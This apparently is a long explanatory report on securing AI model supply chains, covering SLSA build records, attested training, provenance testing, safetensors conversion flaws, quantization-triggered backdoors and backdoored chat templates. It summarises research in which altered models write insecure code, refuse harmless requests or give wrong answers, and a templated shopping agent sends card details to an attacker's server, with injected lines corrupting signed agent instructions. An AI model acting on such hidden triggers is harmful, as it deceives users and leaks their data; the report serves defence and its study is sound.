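Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a scale for how hard a build record is to forge, and also the name of the project that maintains the scale. SLSA's build records use the in-toto format. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) summarizes their contents as the builder's identity, the build instructions, the parameters and the digests of the build's dependencies. SLSA's *Build* track defines four levels.

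| Level | Requirement | Protection | What the contractor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Train the adapter and send the file |
| 1 | A record of how the file came about | Against honest mistakes | Have the training tool write a record, signed or not |
| 2 | A hosted service that writes and signs the record | Against changes after the build | Train on a cloud platform that signs its records |
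| 3 | A hosted service whose jobs cannot affect each other or reach the signing key | Against changes during the build too | Train on a platform hardened in this way |

A record at SLSA level 1 is trivial to forge. Forging one at level 2 takes a deliberate attack, which may still be easy but should deter an employee who fears being fired. At level 3, an attacker has to exploit a weakness in the platform, which SLSA describes as beyond the ability of most adversaries.

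The levels rate the process, not the result. A dishonest contractor could train a backdoored adapter on a level 3 platform and receive an accurate level 3 record. SLSA's full specification states that it does not cover organizations that make malicious software on purpose. It also rates each file separately from the files it depends on, so a level 3 adapter can sit on a level 0 base model. A record does not help a customer who ignores it. According to SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, the levels protect against tampering when the customer checks that the file was made as expected.

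### A record for the support adapter

In plain words, a good record for the shop's adapter would contain the following. The details are invented, and the digests are again shortened.

| Part of the record | Entry | What the shop can check |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Weights a94f…, settings 3d07… | The digests of the files it received |
| Base model | The laboratory's version 1.0, 7c1e… | The laboratory's signed manifest |
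| Training data | 12,400 support tickets in one file, 81d0… | The digest of the file it sent the contractor |
| Training code | A script at commit 4b9e… | The script itself, which a programmer can read |
| Settings | Rank 16, three passes through the data, random seed 42 | The rank, from the adapter file |
| Machine | One rented graphics chip, with driver and library versions | Nothing, because the adapter holds no trace of it |
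| Signer | The training platform | The platform that the contract names |

The training data entry is the most useful to the shop, because the shop supplied the tickets. If somebody added examples to the file after it reached the contractor, the digest in the record would differ from the shop's own. The digest would also differ if the contractor removed customers' names before training. That change is legitimate, but the shop would need a second statement describing it. The check cannot detect bad examples that were already among the tickets when the shop exported them, because all the digests would match.

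A contractor who writes the record by hand can list one file and train on another. A level 2 platform records the job it ran, so the record is harder to falsify, although the contractor's own code still runs on that platform.

Cesarano and Monperrus object that in-toto and SLSA assume repeatable steps with a single parent, while AI models often have several parents and no repeatable step. Having several parents seems the smaller problem, since a build record can list many inputs, as the one above does. Decisions are harder to record. If the contractor trained five adapters and sent the one with the best test score, then both the training data and the choice of test determined which adapter the shop received, but a standard build record has no obvious place for the choice of test.

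### Why outsiders cannot repeat the training

The best way to check an ordinary build record is to rebuild the file and compare digests. This usually fails for training because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in an order that can vary between runs, and a change of driver or software library can also alter the results.

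Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible," which is a little strong for a short adapter run. A contractor can force a fixed order of operations, and a small job might then repeat exactly on identical hardware and software, which the shop is unlikely to have.

The shop therefore has to trust whoever signed the record. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model with a valid record. An investigator who repeats the training on clean machines will get different weights, but this would also happen if the original run had been honest, so the mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

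They suggest reducing how much must be taken on trust. An outsider can repeat steps such as preparing the data and changing the file format, and compare digests, so only the training run depends on the signer's word.

The shop could also train the adapter itself and use that instead of the contractor's, since it has the tickets, the record includes the script, and training a rank-16 adapter takes little compute. The weights would differ slightly, but an attacker who had broken into the contractor's machines couldn't change the shop's weights. This wouldn't remove bad examples from the tickets, and the contractor might reasonably refuse to hand over the script.

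If the shop wants to keep the contractor's file, it can check statistically whether the file matches the reruns. Suppose ten reruns score between 88% and 90% on a set of test questions. A contractor's adapter that scores 89% fits the record, while one that scores 80% probably had different data or settings. This method takes little compute for adapters, but Cesarano and Monperrus note that it does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. A bigger weakness is that an adapter with a backdoor could also score between 88% and 90%, since the test questions would be unlikely to contain the trigger.

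### Training inside attested hardware

The other proposal is to use the hardware to certify the training. Some processors can run a program inside a trusted execution environment, an area whose memory stays private even from the people who operate the machine, and issue a signed report of the software loaded there. An outsider who trusts the chip's manufacturer can then check that a particular training program ran, without trusting the cloud company or the contractor's staff.

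Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built a prototype of this idea at Intel Labs. Before each step, a program running beside the training job computes digests of the inputs and checks them against known good values. The job then runs inside the protected environment. At the end, the program writes a record of the inputs, outputs and system, and signs it with a key that the protected environment generated. Each record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, so if someone replaced an earlier record, it would no longer match the digest in later ones. The records go into an append-only log adapted from Sigstore's.

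Someone checking a model first confirms that the expected parties signed its records and that the digests match. They then check the hardware reports and finally follow the chain of records as far back as their policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs, one for BERT, an older language model, and one for a model that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, and most of the extra time for BERT went into writing the records. These results are preliminary and come from small models. The researchers measured Atlas's speed, but based their claim that it resists tampering on its design.

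Atlas also had a gap in its protection of graphics chips, where most training happens. It protects data moving between the main processor and the graphics chip, but Spoczynski and colleagues found that hardware support for attesting graphics chips themselves was still a problem. Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known flaws and that the log's operators are honest, and it does not cover physical attacks on the machines. SLSA is drafting a Build Environment track with a related aim, detecting tampering with the machines that run builds.

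### A proposed chain from data to answer

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for linked records that run from the training data to each answer a model gives. Sharif submitted it in March to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal, not a standard. IETF drafts last at most six months, and this one was set to expire on October 2, 2026.

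The proposal has five kinds of signed record, covering the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment and each answer. Each contains the digest of the record before it. The training data record uses a Merkle tree, which combines the digests of all the documents in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one digest is left. To prove that one document was in the training set, a company shows the few digests needed to recompute the final digest, about 24 for the 15 million documents in Sharif's example. The contractor could therefore prove to an auditor that it used a particular ticket without revealing the others.

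The format suits an adapter poorly. Its weights record has room for one training data record but not for a base model, the training code or settings such as the number of passes. Of the items in the shop's table, it would cover only the output, the data and the signer. Some of its other fields are plain assertions, such as the claims in the sample training data record that all the data was licensed and that screening flagged no poisoned documents. The company is answerable for the claims it signs, but they could still be false. Sharif also acknowledges that an attacker who obtained the company's main signing key could forge the whole chain.

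### Malicious packages with valid records

Attackers have already published malicious versions of ordinary software with valid build records. On May 11, 2026, they released 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of libraries for building websites. According to SLSA (2026), the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. The attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's automated release system, took the system's digital identity and used it to sign the malicious releases.

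The resulting records named the correct builder, repository and workflow. They were indistinguishable from the records on TanStack's genuine releases because the same release system had produced them. A customer who checked for the expected builder would have accepted the malicious files.

Several news reports described these records as level 3, but SLSA rates npm's built-in records as level 2. It argues that a level 3 platform would have stopped this attack, since the attackers needed one job to tamper with files that another job used, which level 3 forbids. SLSA has an interest in defending its own scale, but the argument looks right for this case. It also notes evidence outside the records. Both runs that published the malicious files ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have cut the exposure by hours. TanStack later removed the risky workflow setting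 and tightened its logins.

The damage went beyond the packages. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reported that the attack reached it the same day. The security firm Mandiant later found no evidence that anyone had altered the code Grafana Labs delivers to its users.

A case three weeks later is more worrying for AI modules. On June 1, attackers used a Red Hat employee's stolen GitHub account to add malicious code to several of the company's repositories, bypassing review. Unit 42 reports that at least 32 packages, with a combined total of about 80,000 weekly downloads, were published with valid SLSA records. The build system worked correctly but the source code was malicious, so a level 3 platform would probably have produced the same packages. SLSA's newer Source Track, which records whether a change went through review, is a better defense. The support tickets have the same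 weakness as Red Hat's source code, because a sound training process will learn whatever someone has planted in them, and few companies review their training examples the way programmers review code.

Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of one package in August, all with valid records. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package of this kind in September. In July, GitHub, which owns npm, had described changes to both services to counter such attacks in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026).

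### Signed instructions that were wrong before signing

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that measured the same weakness in AI agents. In the systems studied, one agent reads a user's request and passes the requirements to other agents, which carry out the request. The first agent wrote the requirements as a list, with an exact quotation from the request for each item. Ordinary code then signed the list and checked the final decision against it. The tasks were synthetic, so the researchers could score every decision exactly.

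Signing the lists protected against tampering in transit. When an attacker altered the list, Qwen3-8B's final decisions broke a requirement in 79.2% of runs with unsigned lists and in none with signed ones. The researchers then added one adversarial line before the first agent wrote the list.

| Model | Decisions that broke a requirement, signed list | The same, with one adversarial line before signing |
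|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every violation under this attack, the list was already corrupt when the code signed it. The other agents then received the corrupt list unaltered, with a valid signature. All three models are fairly small, so the percentages may not carry over to stronger ones, but the signature would be valid with any model.

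Chen and colleagues also tested a set of checks to run before signing. The checks blocked all the injected violations but also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. The researchers treat the result as a best case because they based the checks' word lists on the same fixed templates that the attacks used.

A build record for an adapter has the same limit. It is good evidence of what the signer stated, but someone still has to check whether the statement was true and whether the inputs were good.

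### Inferring a model's parent from its answers

Most modules on public registries have no signed record. A tester can still sometimes work out whether one model derives from another by comparing their answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that only requires sending prompts to each model.

The tester chooses T random prompts whose next token is hard to guess, since any model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. The similarity of the suspected parent f and the suspected child g is the share of prompts on which they agree:

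μ = (number of prompts where f and g give the same next token) / T

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester compares that number with how often g agrees with several control models that are certainly not its parents. The tester identifies f as a parent only if f agrees with g significantly more often than every control does.

Suppose the shop wants to know whether the outside account's 4-bit copy comes from the laboratory's model. It sends 1,000 prompts, and the copy agrees with the laboratory's model on 620 and with the closest control on 410. The gap is more than nine times what chance would typically produce, so the copy almost certainly derives from the laboratory's model. If the copy had agreed with the laboratory's model on only 430, the gap would be smaller than typical chance variation, and the shop could conclude nothing. With several controls, the test requires stronger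 evidence for each comparison to keep the overall chance of a false alarm from sampling luck at 5% or less.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the real parent-child pairs. With more prompts, it found more pairs but also reported more false matches, because it began to pick up faint similarities between unrelated models. Choosing prompts more carefully reduced the number needed from 3,000 to 500 with little loss. When the tester already suspected a particular parent, as the shop does, nearly every reported match was correct.

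The accuracy of the results depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the reported parents were correct in a collection of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% in a more varied collection that included medical and coding models. A medical model needs other medical models as controls, or the ordinary resemblance between two of them will look like evidence that they are related. Heavy retraining can also hide a real parent. Nikolić and colleagues did not test models whose origin had been deliberately disguised, so a negative result is weak evidence when the publisher has a reason to lie. The shop's 8-billion-weight model is also larger than any they tested.

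A match would show the shop which parent model a copy came from, but not what someone changed afterwards. A 4-bit copy with a backdoor would still agree with the laboratory's model on nearly all random prompts, so it would pass the test.

Comparing answers also cannot connect a model to its training data, because it needs a suspected parent model to compare against. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of images and captions used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its report recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that nobody could automate this, because no software linked the dataset to the models trained on it. A registry could have found those models with a search only if their records had listed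 LAION-5B by its digest.

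## Checking what a converter did to a model

The shop can tell where the outside account's 4-bit copy came from by comparing answers, but not what else the account changed. The laboratory's signature doesn't help because it covers only the original files. Even a converter that changes only the file format and keeps every weight the same produces a file with a new digest, because the new format arranges the bytes differently.

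Many operators are in the same position as the shop. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that companies that train large models usually publish them at full precision, before any quantization, and that community members make most of the smaller files people actually run. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, and GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantized models on the site. Repositories averaged about ten files each, probably because people who quantize a model tend to publish it at several precisions. Each file has its own digest, so checking one does not cover the others.

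### The conversion service that outsiders could take over

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022. To move existing models to it, the company offered a free service that converted a model from PyTorch's older, pickle-based format and proposed adding the safetensors copy to the model's repository. The proposals came from a bot account, SFconvertbot, and the repository's owner could accept or ignore them. Anyone could ask the service to convert any public model, including someone else's.

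The service had to open each old file to convert it, and opening such a file can run code hidden inside. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that an attacker could use a specially made model to take control of the service. The attacker could then have stolen the bot's credentials and sent proposals in its name to every repository on the site. The attacker could also have altered every model that other people converted afterwards, and gained access to the private repositories of anyone who converted a private model.

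HiddenLayer stopped once it had confirmed the problem. It did not take the credentials, and told Hugging Face before publishing. It reported no actual tampering but asked whether someone else had found the weakness first.

Hugging Face was already running the service in a container, an isolated environment for programs. This protected the company's own systems better than its users, because the bot's credentials were in the same container as the strangers' files. An operator who converts unfamiliar models should therefore use a machine that holds no passwords or upload tokens.

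The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then. Among the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten from Microsoft, HiddenLayer found that those that had accepted the bot's changes had 16.3 million downloads in the previous month. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) found the bot's proposals in 35,094 repositories, but owners had merged only 13.9% of them. This casts doubt on HiddenLayer's statement that people widely accepted the proposals "without dispute." The share of the bot's proposals that owners merged rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024, while the share for proposals from Hugging Face's own staff was 93%.

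Malicious proposals would therefore probably have failed at most repositories, but a handful of popular models would have been enough to reach millions of downloads. The demonstration on a model's page also runs the converted file even if the owner never merges the proposal, according to the message that Hugging Face attaches to each one.

### An earlier warning and the later fix

Hugging Face had heard about the weakness almost a year earlier. In March 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library, and Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. One of its ten findings was that the conversion script could run an attacker's code. The reviewers didn't know whether Hugging Face used the script on its site, so they left the severity "undetermined." They recommended adding a warning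 in the short term and, in the long term, either loading files more safely or removing the script.

Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and in April the reviewers marked the finding as resolved. The prompt may help someone who runs the script by hand, but it doesn't protect an automated service that opens strangers' files, which is where HiddenLayer found the problem.

The hosted converter's current code does what the reviewers recommended for the long term. It loads only weights and rejects files that contain anything suspicious. After writing the new file, the converter reopens it, compares every tensor with the original, and stops if any differ. Hugging Face does not seem to have announced when it made the change. Casey and colleagues noticed a burst of 131 conversions on March 27, 2024, and guessed that a fixed version had just come out, but found no firm evidence.

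People can also run the script on their own computers, which Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* suggests for larger models. *Free Hugs*, a blog post from after August 2024 by the security company Checkmarx, found that the copy in the safetensors library still loaded files unsafely after prompting the user. It advised readers to "never trust conversion tools to safely defuse suspicious models" without reviewing the models first. The danger is now smaller for people with current software because, according to PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch has loaded only weights by default since version 2.6, although a program can still use the old behavior.

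Converting a file to safetensors doesn't remove the original. Casey and colleagues examined older repositories that had added a safetensors copy and found that 98.7% still kept the PyTorch file, so an operator should check which of the two their software opens. A faithful conversion also preserves the model's behavior, including any backdoor trained into the weights.

The Trail of Bits review also found that a safetensors file could carry extra data after the weights, so two programs might read the same file as two different models. Comparing digests would not have revealed this, because both programs would have opened identical bytes. Hugging Face changed the library to reject such files.

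### Converters that make mistakes

Most bad conversions probably involve no attacker, as with the Tajik lab's 4-bit upload that was missing layers. Casey and colleagues read the 27 bot proposals that had comments from at least two people. The owners mainly wanted to know whether the converted file worked. Some reported files that crashed on loading or performed worse than the original. One converted file gave the ordinary model's answers instead of the refined version's. For the shop, this would mean an assistant that still answered fluently but had lost everything the contractor taught it.

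Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, studied two converters that turn models into ONNX, a format for moving models between different software. They sorted 200 resolved bug reports by symptom. In 56% the conversion crashed, and in 33% it produced a model that looked valid but computed the wrong thing. These faulty models are more dangerous than crashes because nothing prompts the user to look for a fault.

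They then converted models themselves and ran each original and its converted version on the same inputs. The outputs disagreed for 20 of 1,605 real models from Hugging Face (about 1%) and for 320 of 3,544 randomly generated artificial models (9%). A converter that has handled a thousand ordinary models may therefore still fail on one with an unusual structure. The shop's model comes from a well-known laboratory, so it is more likely to resemble the Hugging Face models.

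The 1% may overstate the harm. Jajal and colleagues counted a disagreement if any number in the output differed by 0.0000001 or more, while another testing tool allows differences of 0.001, ten thousand times as large. Some of the 20 models may have given practically the same answers after conversion as before.

A limit that strict is reasonable when a converter is supposed to preserve the numbers, but it is useless for quantization, which changes them on purpose. Nearly every output of a 4-bit copy would fail the test, even if the copy were excellent. Someone checking a quantized model has to compare its behavior with the original's, which is harder than comparing numbers and makes harmful changes easier to miss.

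### Behavior that appears only after quantization

Simple quantization methods divide the weights into small blocks, scale each block by its largest weight and round every weight to the nearest value on a short list. At 4 bits, the list has at most 16 values. Rounding can turn different weights into the same value. Rounding to the nearest tenth, for example, turns both 0.26 and 0.34 into 0.3. So two full-precision models that behave differently could, in principle, become the same quantized model.

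*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) shows that this can happen with language models. Egashira, Vero and colleagues altered several open models of roughly 1 to 7 billion weights so that they behaved normally at full precision and badly once quantized. One version wrote insecure code, another refused harmless requests, and a third mentioned McDonald's in its answers. The table gives some of the results, with the quantized models at 8 bits.

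| Model and behavior | Before the researchers altered it | Altered, full precision | Altered, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b, code without the tested flaws | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Phi-2, code without the tested flaws | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-2b, refusals of harmless requests | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemma-2b, answers that mention McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 74.5% |

The altered StarCoder and Phi-2 models wrote safer code at full precision than the originals, so a careful user comparing published scores might have preferred them. Standard tests would not have revealed the alteration in the quantized versions either. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the altered StarCoder-3b scored 24.9% at full precision and 25.7% at 8 bits.

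*Mind the Gap* (2025) found the same weakness in three models across nine GGUF quantization types, including more complex ones that choose rounded values to minimize error. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) continues this research.

The quantizing tool works correctly in all these experiments, so someone who downloaded such a model, checked its publisher's signature and quantized it on a clean machine would still end up with the harmful version. This can happen only if the publisher of the full-precision model is dishonest or took the weights from someone who was. The shop faces little risk of this with a model signed by a well-known laboratory, but much more with a finetune from an account it has never heard of.

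Egashira and colleagues tested a defense that adds small random changes, or noise, to the weights before quantizing. On Phi-2, the right amount of noise raised the quantized model's rate of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5% and left its scores on ordinary coding tasks about the same. A tenth as much noise raised the rate to only 32.6%, while ten times as much cut the model's full-precision coding score from 48.7 to 9.8. The researchers tried this on a single model, for one kind of harm and one method of quantization. They warn that noise could have effects that benchmarks do not measure, so it is too early for operators to rely on it.

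They also suggest using training methods that keep weights small, which made the attack less successful, and having registries test how models behave once quantized. They found no such testing on registries in 2024. Users can already follow their simpler advice, which is to test the quantized model before deploying it. An operator who evaluates only the full-precision version has not tested the 4-bit model its customers will use.

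### Four ways to check a conversion

The shop has four options, and it can combine them.

| Check | What the shop needs | What a good result establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the signed original itself | The laboratory's files, a converter and a suitable computer | No outsider altered the copy | Faults in the converter and bad behavior in the original |
| Repeat the outside account's conversion and compare digests | The exact original, converter version and settings | The account's file is what the converter produces from that original | The same things |
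| Require a signed record of the conversion | An account willing to supply one | Who says they converted which file, and how | False statements |
| Compare answers on a fixed set of prompts | Both versions running, and good prompts | The versions behave alike on those prompts | Anything the prompts do not bring out |

The shop's best choice is to convert the model itself, because the simple rounding methods need little computing power and the original is a 16 GB download. After verifying the original files, the shop still has to trust the converter, so it should pin the converter's version too.

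More elaborate methods try to reduce rounding error, often by adjusting the result to a sample of text. Egashira and colleagues explain that these methods take considerable resources, so one party usually quantizes the model once and distributes it. An operator who wants such a copy may have to accept someone else's.

The shop could then try to repeat the conversion. With a simple rounding method, the same original, converter version and settings should give the same file every time. If the shop gets 20bd…, the digest already on its list, that is excellent evidence that the account altered nothing. A different digest is much weaker evidence of tampering. The account may have used an older version of the converter or a different revision of the original, since the shop's list gives the revision as "unknown." It may also have edited only the chat template or the descriptive labels inside the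 GGUF file. The shop should therefore compare the weights table by table, as Hugging Face's converter does, and examine everything else separately.

The elaborate methods are harder to repeat. The shop would need the same sample text, and even then, small differences in the order of calculations might change some of the rounded values, so it could conclude very little from a mismatch.

A signed conversion record could be an in-toto statement listing the digests of the original and the converted copy, the converter's version and its settings. An anonymous account could sign a false record, but for simple methods, anyone can use a published record to repeat the conversion and check the result, which gives the account a good reason to be honest.

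### Comparing three versions of the shop's model

Comparing answers works with every kind of quantization and is the only one of the four checks that can catch a bad original model. Suppose the shop writes 500 test prompts, of which 400 are ordinary questions with known answers from old support tickets and 100 are refund requests that its policy requires the assistant to refuse.

The shop runs the prompts through three models: the laboratory's original, a 4-bit copy the shop made, and the outside account's 4-bit copy. All three use the same adapter, system prompt and chat template, so any differences should come from the base weights. The shop also sets each model to always choose the most likely next word, to avoid random variation. These results are invented for illustration.

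| Result | Original, 16 bits | Shop's own 4-bit copy | Outside account's 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions answered correctly, out of 400 | 368 | 361 | 360 |
| Refunds wrongly approved, out of 100 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Overall score | 93.4% | 91.8% | 89.2% |

If the shop had compared only the overall scores of the original and the outside copy, it would have seen a drop of 4.2 points and might have blamed rounding. The shop's own copy shows that rounding lowers the score by about 1.6 points and barely affects refunds. The outside copy answers ordinary questions as well as the shop's copy, but it wrongly approves seven times as many refunds. If the two copies were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one comparison in a hundred.

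This doesn't prove that the account tampered with the model. The account may have started from an older revision or used a cruder method. The shop has little reason to find out, because its own copy now performs better.

The comparison between the original and the shop's own copy is still worth making every time, since it would show a converter fault or a behavior that appears only after quantization. The shop should repeat it with the same prompts whenever it updates the converter, the adapter or the base model, so that it can compare the new results with the old.

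The choice of prompts matters more than their number. The altered models in the experiments kept their general-knowledge scores, so a public benchmark would have been a poor test. The shop should test for behavior that would cost it money or embarrass it, such as approving refunds, adding links to outside sites or refusing reasonable questions.

The number of prompts still matters for rare faults. If a copy misbehaves on 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n prompts is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 prompts and less than 1% for 500. If the shop sees no misbehavior in 500 prompts, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate on similar prompts is below 3/500, or 0.6%. This assumes that somebody would recognize the misbehavior, which is easier with a wrongly approved refund than with a subtle flaw in code. The estimate also applies only to prompts like those in the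 set, and a backdoor could depend on an odd phrase that none of the 500 contains.

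## Reviewing chat templates, system prompts and agent skills

A reviewer can find a trigger phrase in a chat template, system prompt or agent skill by reading the file, which isn't possible with a model's weights. This should make profiles the easiest modules to review, but many operators never open them because they look like settings. Fogel (2026) complains in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that chat templates are "not yet treated as security-relevant code."

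Chat templates, the least familiar profiles, mark where the system prompt ends and where each message begins, in the layout the model learned during training. According to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, the template that comes with Google's Gemma 4 is a program of about 250 lines that runs every time someone adds a message. A template can also add hidden text, as the Mir2k and timdedid templates did.

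### What an altered template can do

Fogel and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu measured how much harm such added text can cause. They added fewer than ten lines to the template of each of eighteen open models, without changing the weights. The models came from seven families and ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. When a user's message contained a chosen phrase, the added lines put a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, the model received the same text as with the original template.

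In one experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions. With the original template and no phrase, accuracy averaged 90%. Adding the phrase alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than 2 points on average. With both, accuracy fell to 15%. The wrong answers were as fluent as the right ones. For example, one model named Sydney as the capital of Australia.

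Choosing a larger model would not have helped. Within the Llama family, the smallest model still answered 19% of the questions correctly when triggered, while the 70-billion-weight model answered 0.2%. This is probably because larger models follow instructions more reliably, including hidden ones, although Fogel and colleagues did not establish the cause. Qwen3-4B was the main exception and kept 68% accuracy. The engine, the program that runs the model, also made little difference. When the tests were repeated with three models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, the results varied by less than 5% on average.

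Altered templates also compromised agents. In one demonstration, a shopping agent with an altered template sent made-up card details to the researchers' own server in all four trials in which it reached a checkout. It also completed each purchase normally, so a real customer would have noticed nothing. In AgentDojo, a set of tests that expose agents to malicious instructions while they work, three models carried out the hidden instruction in 61%, 69% and 19% of triggered runs. One of AgentDojo's defenses, which marks off outside material such as emails, made no measurable difference because the template's text came before any of that material. Filters on customers' messages can also miss the attack, since the message itself may be innocent.

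Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files that the team uploaded and later removed. Those scanners look for malware and file formats that can run code, and a template that only adds text to a conversation is neither. Pillar Security has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a product that detects bad templates, but the researchers kept a screenshot of one file's clean scan.

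They reported the problem to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025. A week later the company replied that it did not consider this a vulnerability in its system and planned no immediate change, but would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Neither company had committed to a fix when the team wrote its paper in 2026. Hugging Face's answer looks complacent given the Mir2k and timdedid models, which appeared on its platform later that year.

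### Sandboxes, comparisons and scanners

One of the three defenses Fogel and colleagues discuss is a sandbox, which stops a template from accessing the rest of the computer. In 2024, a researcher found that templates could run arbitrary code through llama-cpp-python, a popular library for running GGUF files, and the maintainers fixed this by sandboxing templates. But even fully patched software will still run an altered template that only adds text, because it uses features that every template needs.

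Another defense is to extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it, line by line, with the one in the laboratory's original repository. Any lines that somebody added will show up. Suppose the shop does this with the outside account's 4-bit copy and finds three differences:

| Difference from the laboratory's template | Likely reason | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| An extra blank line after each message | An accident | Keep it only if the tests still pass |
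| New lines that describe the order-lookup tool to the model | A repair for a particular engine | Test order lookups with both versions |
| Lines that look for certain words in the customer's message and then add an instruction | No good reason in a shop's assistant | Refuse the file |

The comparison takes little effort and works well for one file, but the operator needs an original to compare with. Many people also edit templates for good reasons, such as adding their own safety rules, so Fogel and colleagues expect too many false alarms for the method to be practical across a whole registry.

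A survey from September 2026 supports them. It used *ggufdoctor*, an open-source tool that checks templates in GGUF files, on the 400 most downloaded GGUF repositories, with at most two from any publisher. Only 185 could be compared with the parent model they came from. Of the others, 71 named no parent, 59 named one that no longer existed on Hugging Face, 23 had a parent that required accepting a license agreement, 21 had a parent with no template, and 41 were not chat models.

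Of the 185, 26 (14%) gave the model different text than the original template would have. Weighted by downloads, the share was 27%. One of the 26 was Qwen's own GGUF release, which didn't match Qwen's source model. Nothing in the survey suggests an attack. Publishers edit templates to work around engine bugs or add tool support, and sometimes they break something. In 20 of the 26 cases, the difference appeared when the model had tools to use. This matters to the shop because its assistant looks up orders with a tool, so it could chat normally and still get the lookups wrong.

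The tool runs both templates on ten fixed conversations and compares the results, so it ignores cosmetic edits. It could also miss an instruction that appears only after a particular phrase, because the ten conversations may not include that phrase. The shop should use the tool to find faults, but read the templates to check for tampering.

The third defense is a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns, such as a template that checks the user's message for certain words and then adds an instruction containing a web address. Each of those features has innocent uses, but the combination is rare. Fogel and colleagues believe such a scanner would have caught the two altered files in their agent demonstrations, but they acknowledge that an attacker who expected it could disguise the pattern. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence than a line-by-line match with the original.

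In November 2026, two of the researchers presented a newer scanner at a conference. According to OWASP (2026), it combines fixed rules with a model they trained on a large collection of public templates. They have also proposed that CycloneDX, the format for bills of materials, give each template an entry that its publisher can sign. This would improve on an entry that records only the name "ChatML."

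A template that passes review may be replaced when the model is imported. According to the documentation for *ggufdoctor*, Ollama compares the template in an imported GGUF file with a list of known ones and may substitute its own version. This is uncommon, since Ollama recognized only one of the ten real templates in the tool's test set, but the shop should still check the text that its server sends to the model.

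### What surveys of public templates found

Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes how the data analysis company Splunk searched for bad templates. In January 2026, Hugging Face listed about 156,000 GGUF models. Downloading them all would have been very slow, so Hodgkinson's program fetched only about the first 20 MB of each file, which holds the template. Removing duplicates and other noise left about 50 templates worth reading.

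Hodgkinson looked mainly for mismatches between the template that a repository displays, which a user would naturally inspect, and the one inside the file, which the engine runs. Those found involved style or support for different engines. Hodgkinson found no malicious template and concluded that the danger was plausible but not yet exploited.

Hodgkinson's survey is reassuring about January, but Fogel counted around 2,600 models with distinct templates that month. The two surveys may have defined "distinct" differently, or Hodgkinson's filtering may have removed templates that nobody had read. By late November, Düzgün's scan had found five malicious models among more than 570,000 templates, or roughly one in 114,000.

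That figure and the *ggufdoctor* survey together show why registries struggle with this problem. If about one popular template in seven differs from its original, a registry that investigated every difference would look at thousands of benign edits for each attack. The shop has only one template to check, so a false alarm would take it an afternoon at most.

### Prompt changes made by an operator's own staff

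The shop's support team wrote the system prompt, so there is no outside publisher to check. The danger is that a staff member changes it, on purpose or by mistake, and no colleague reviews the change.

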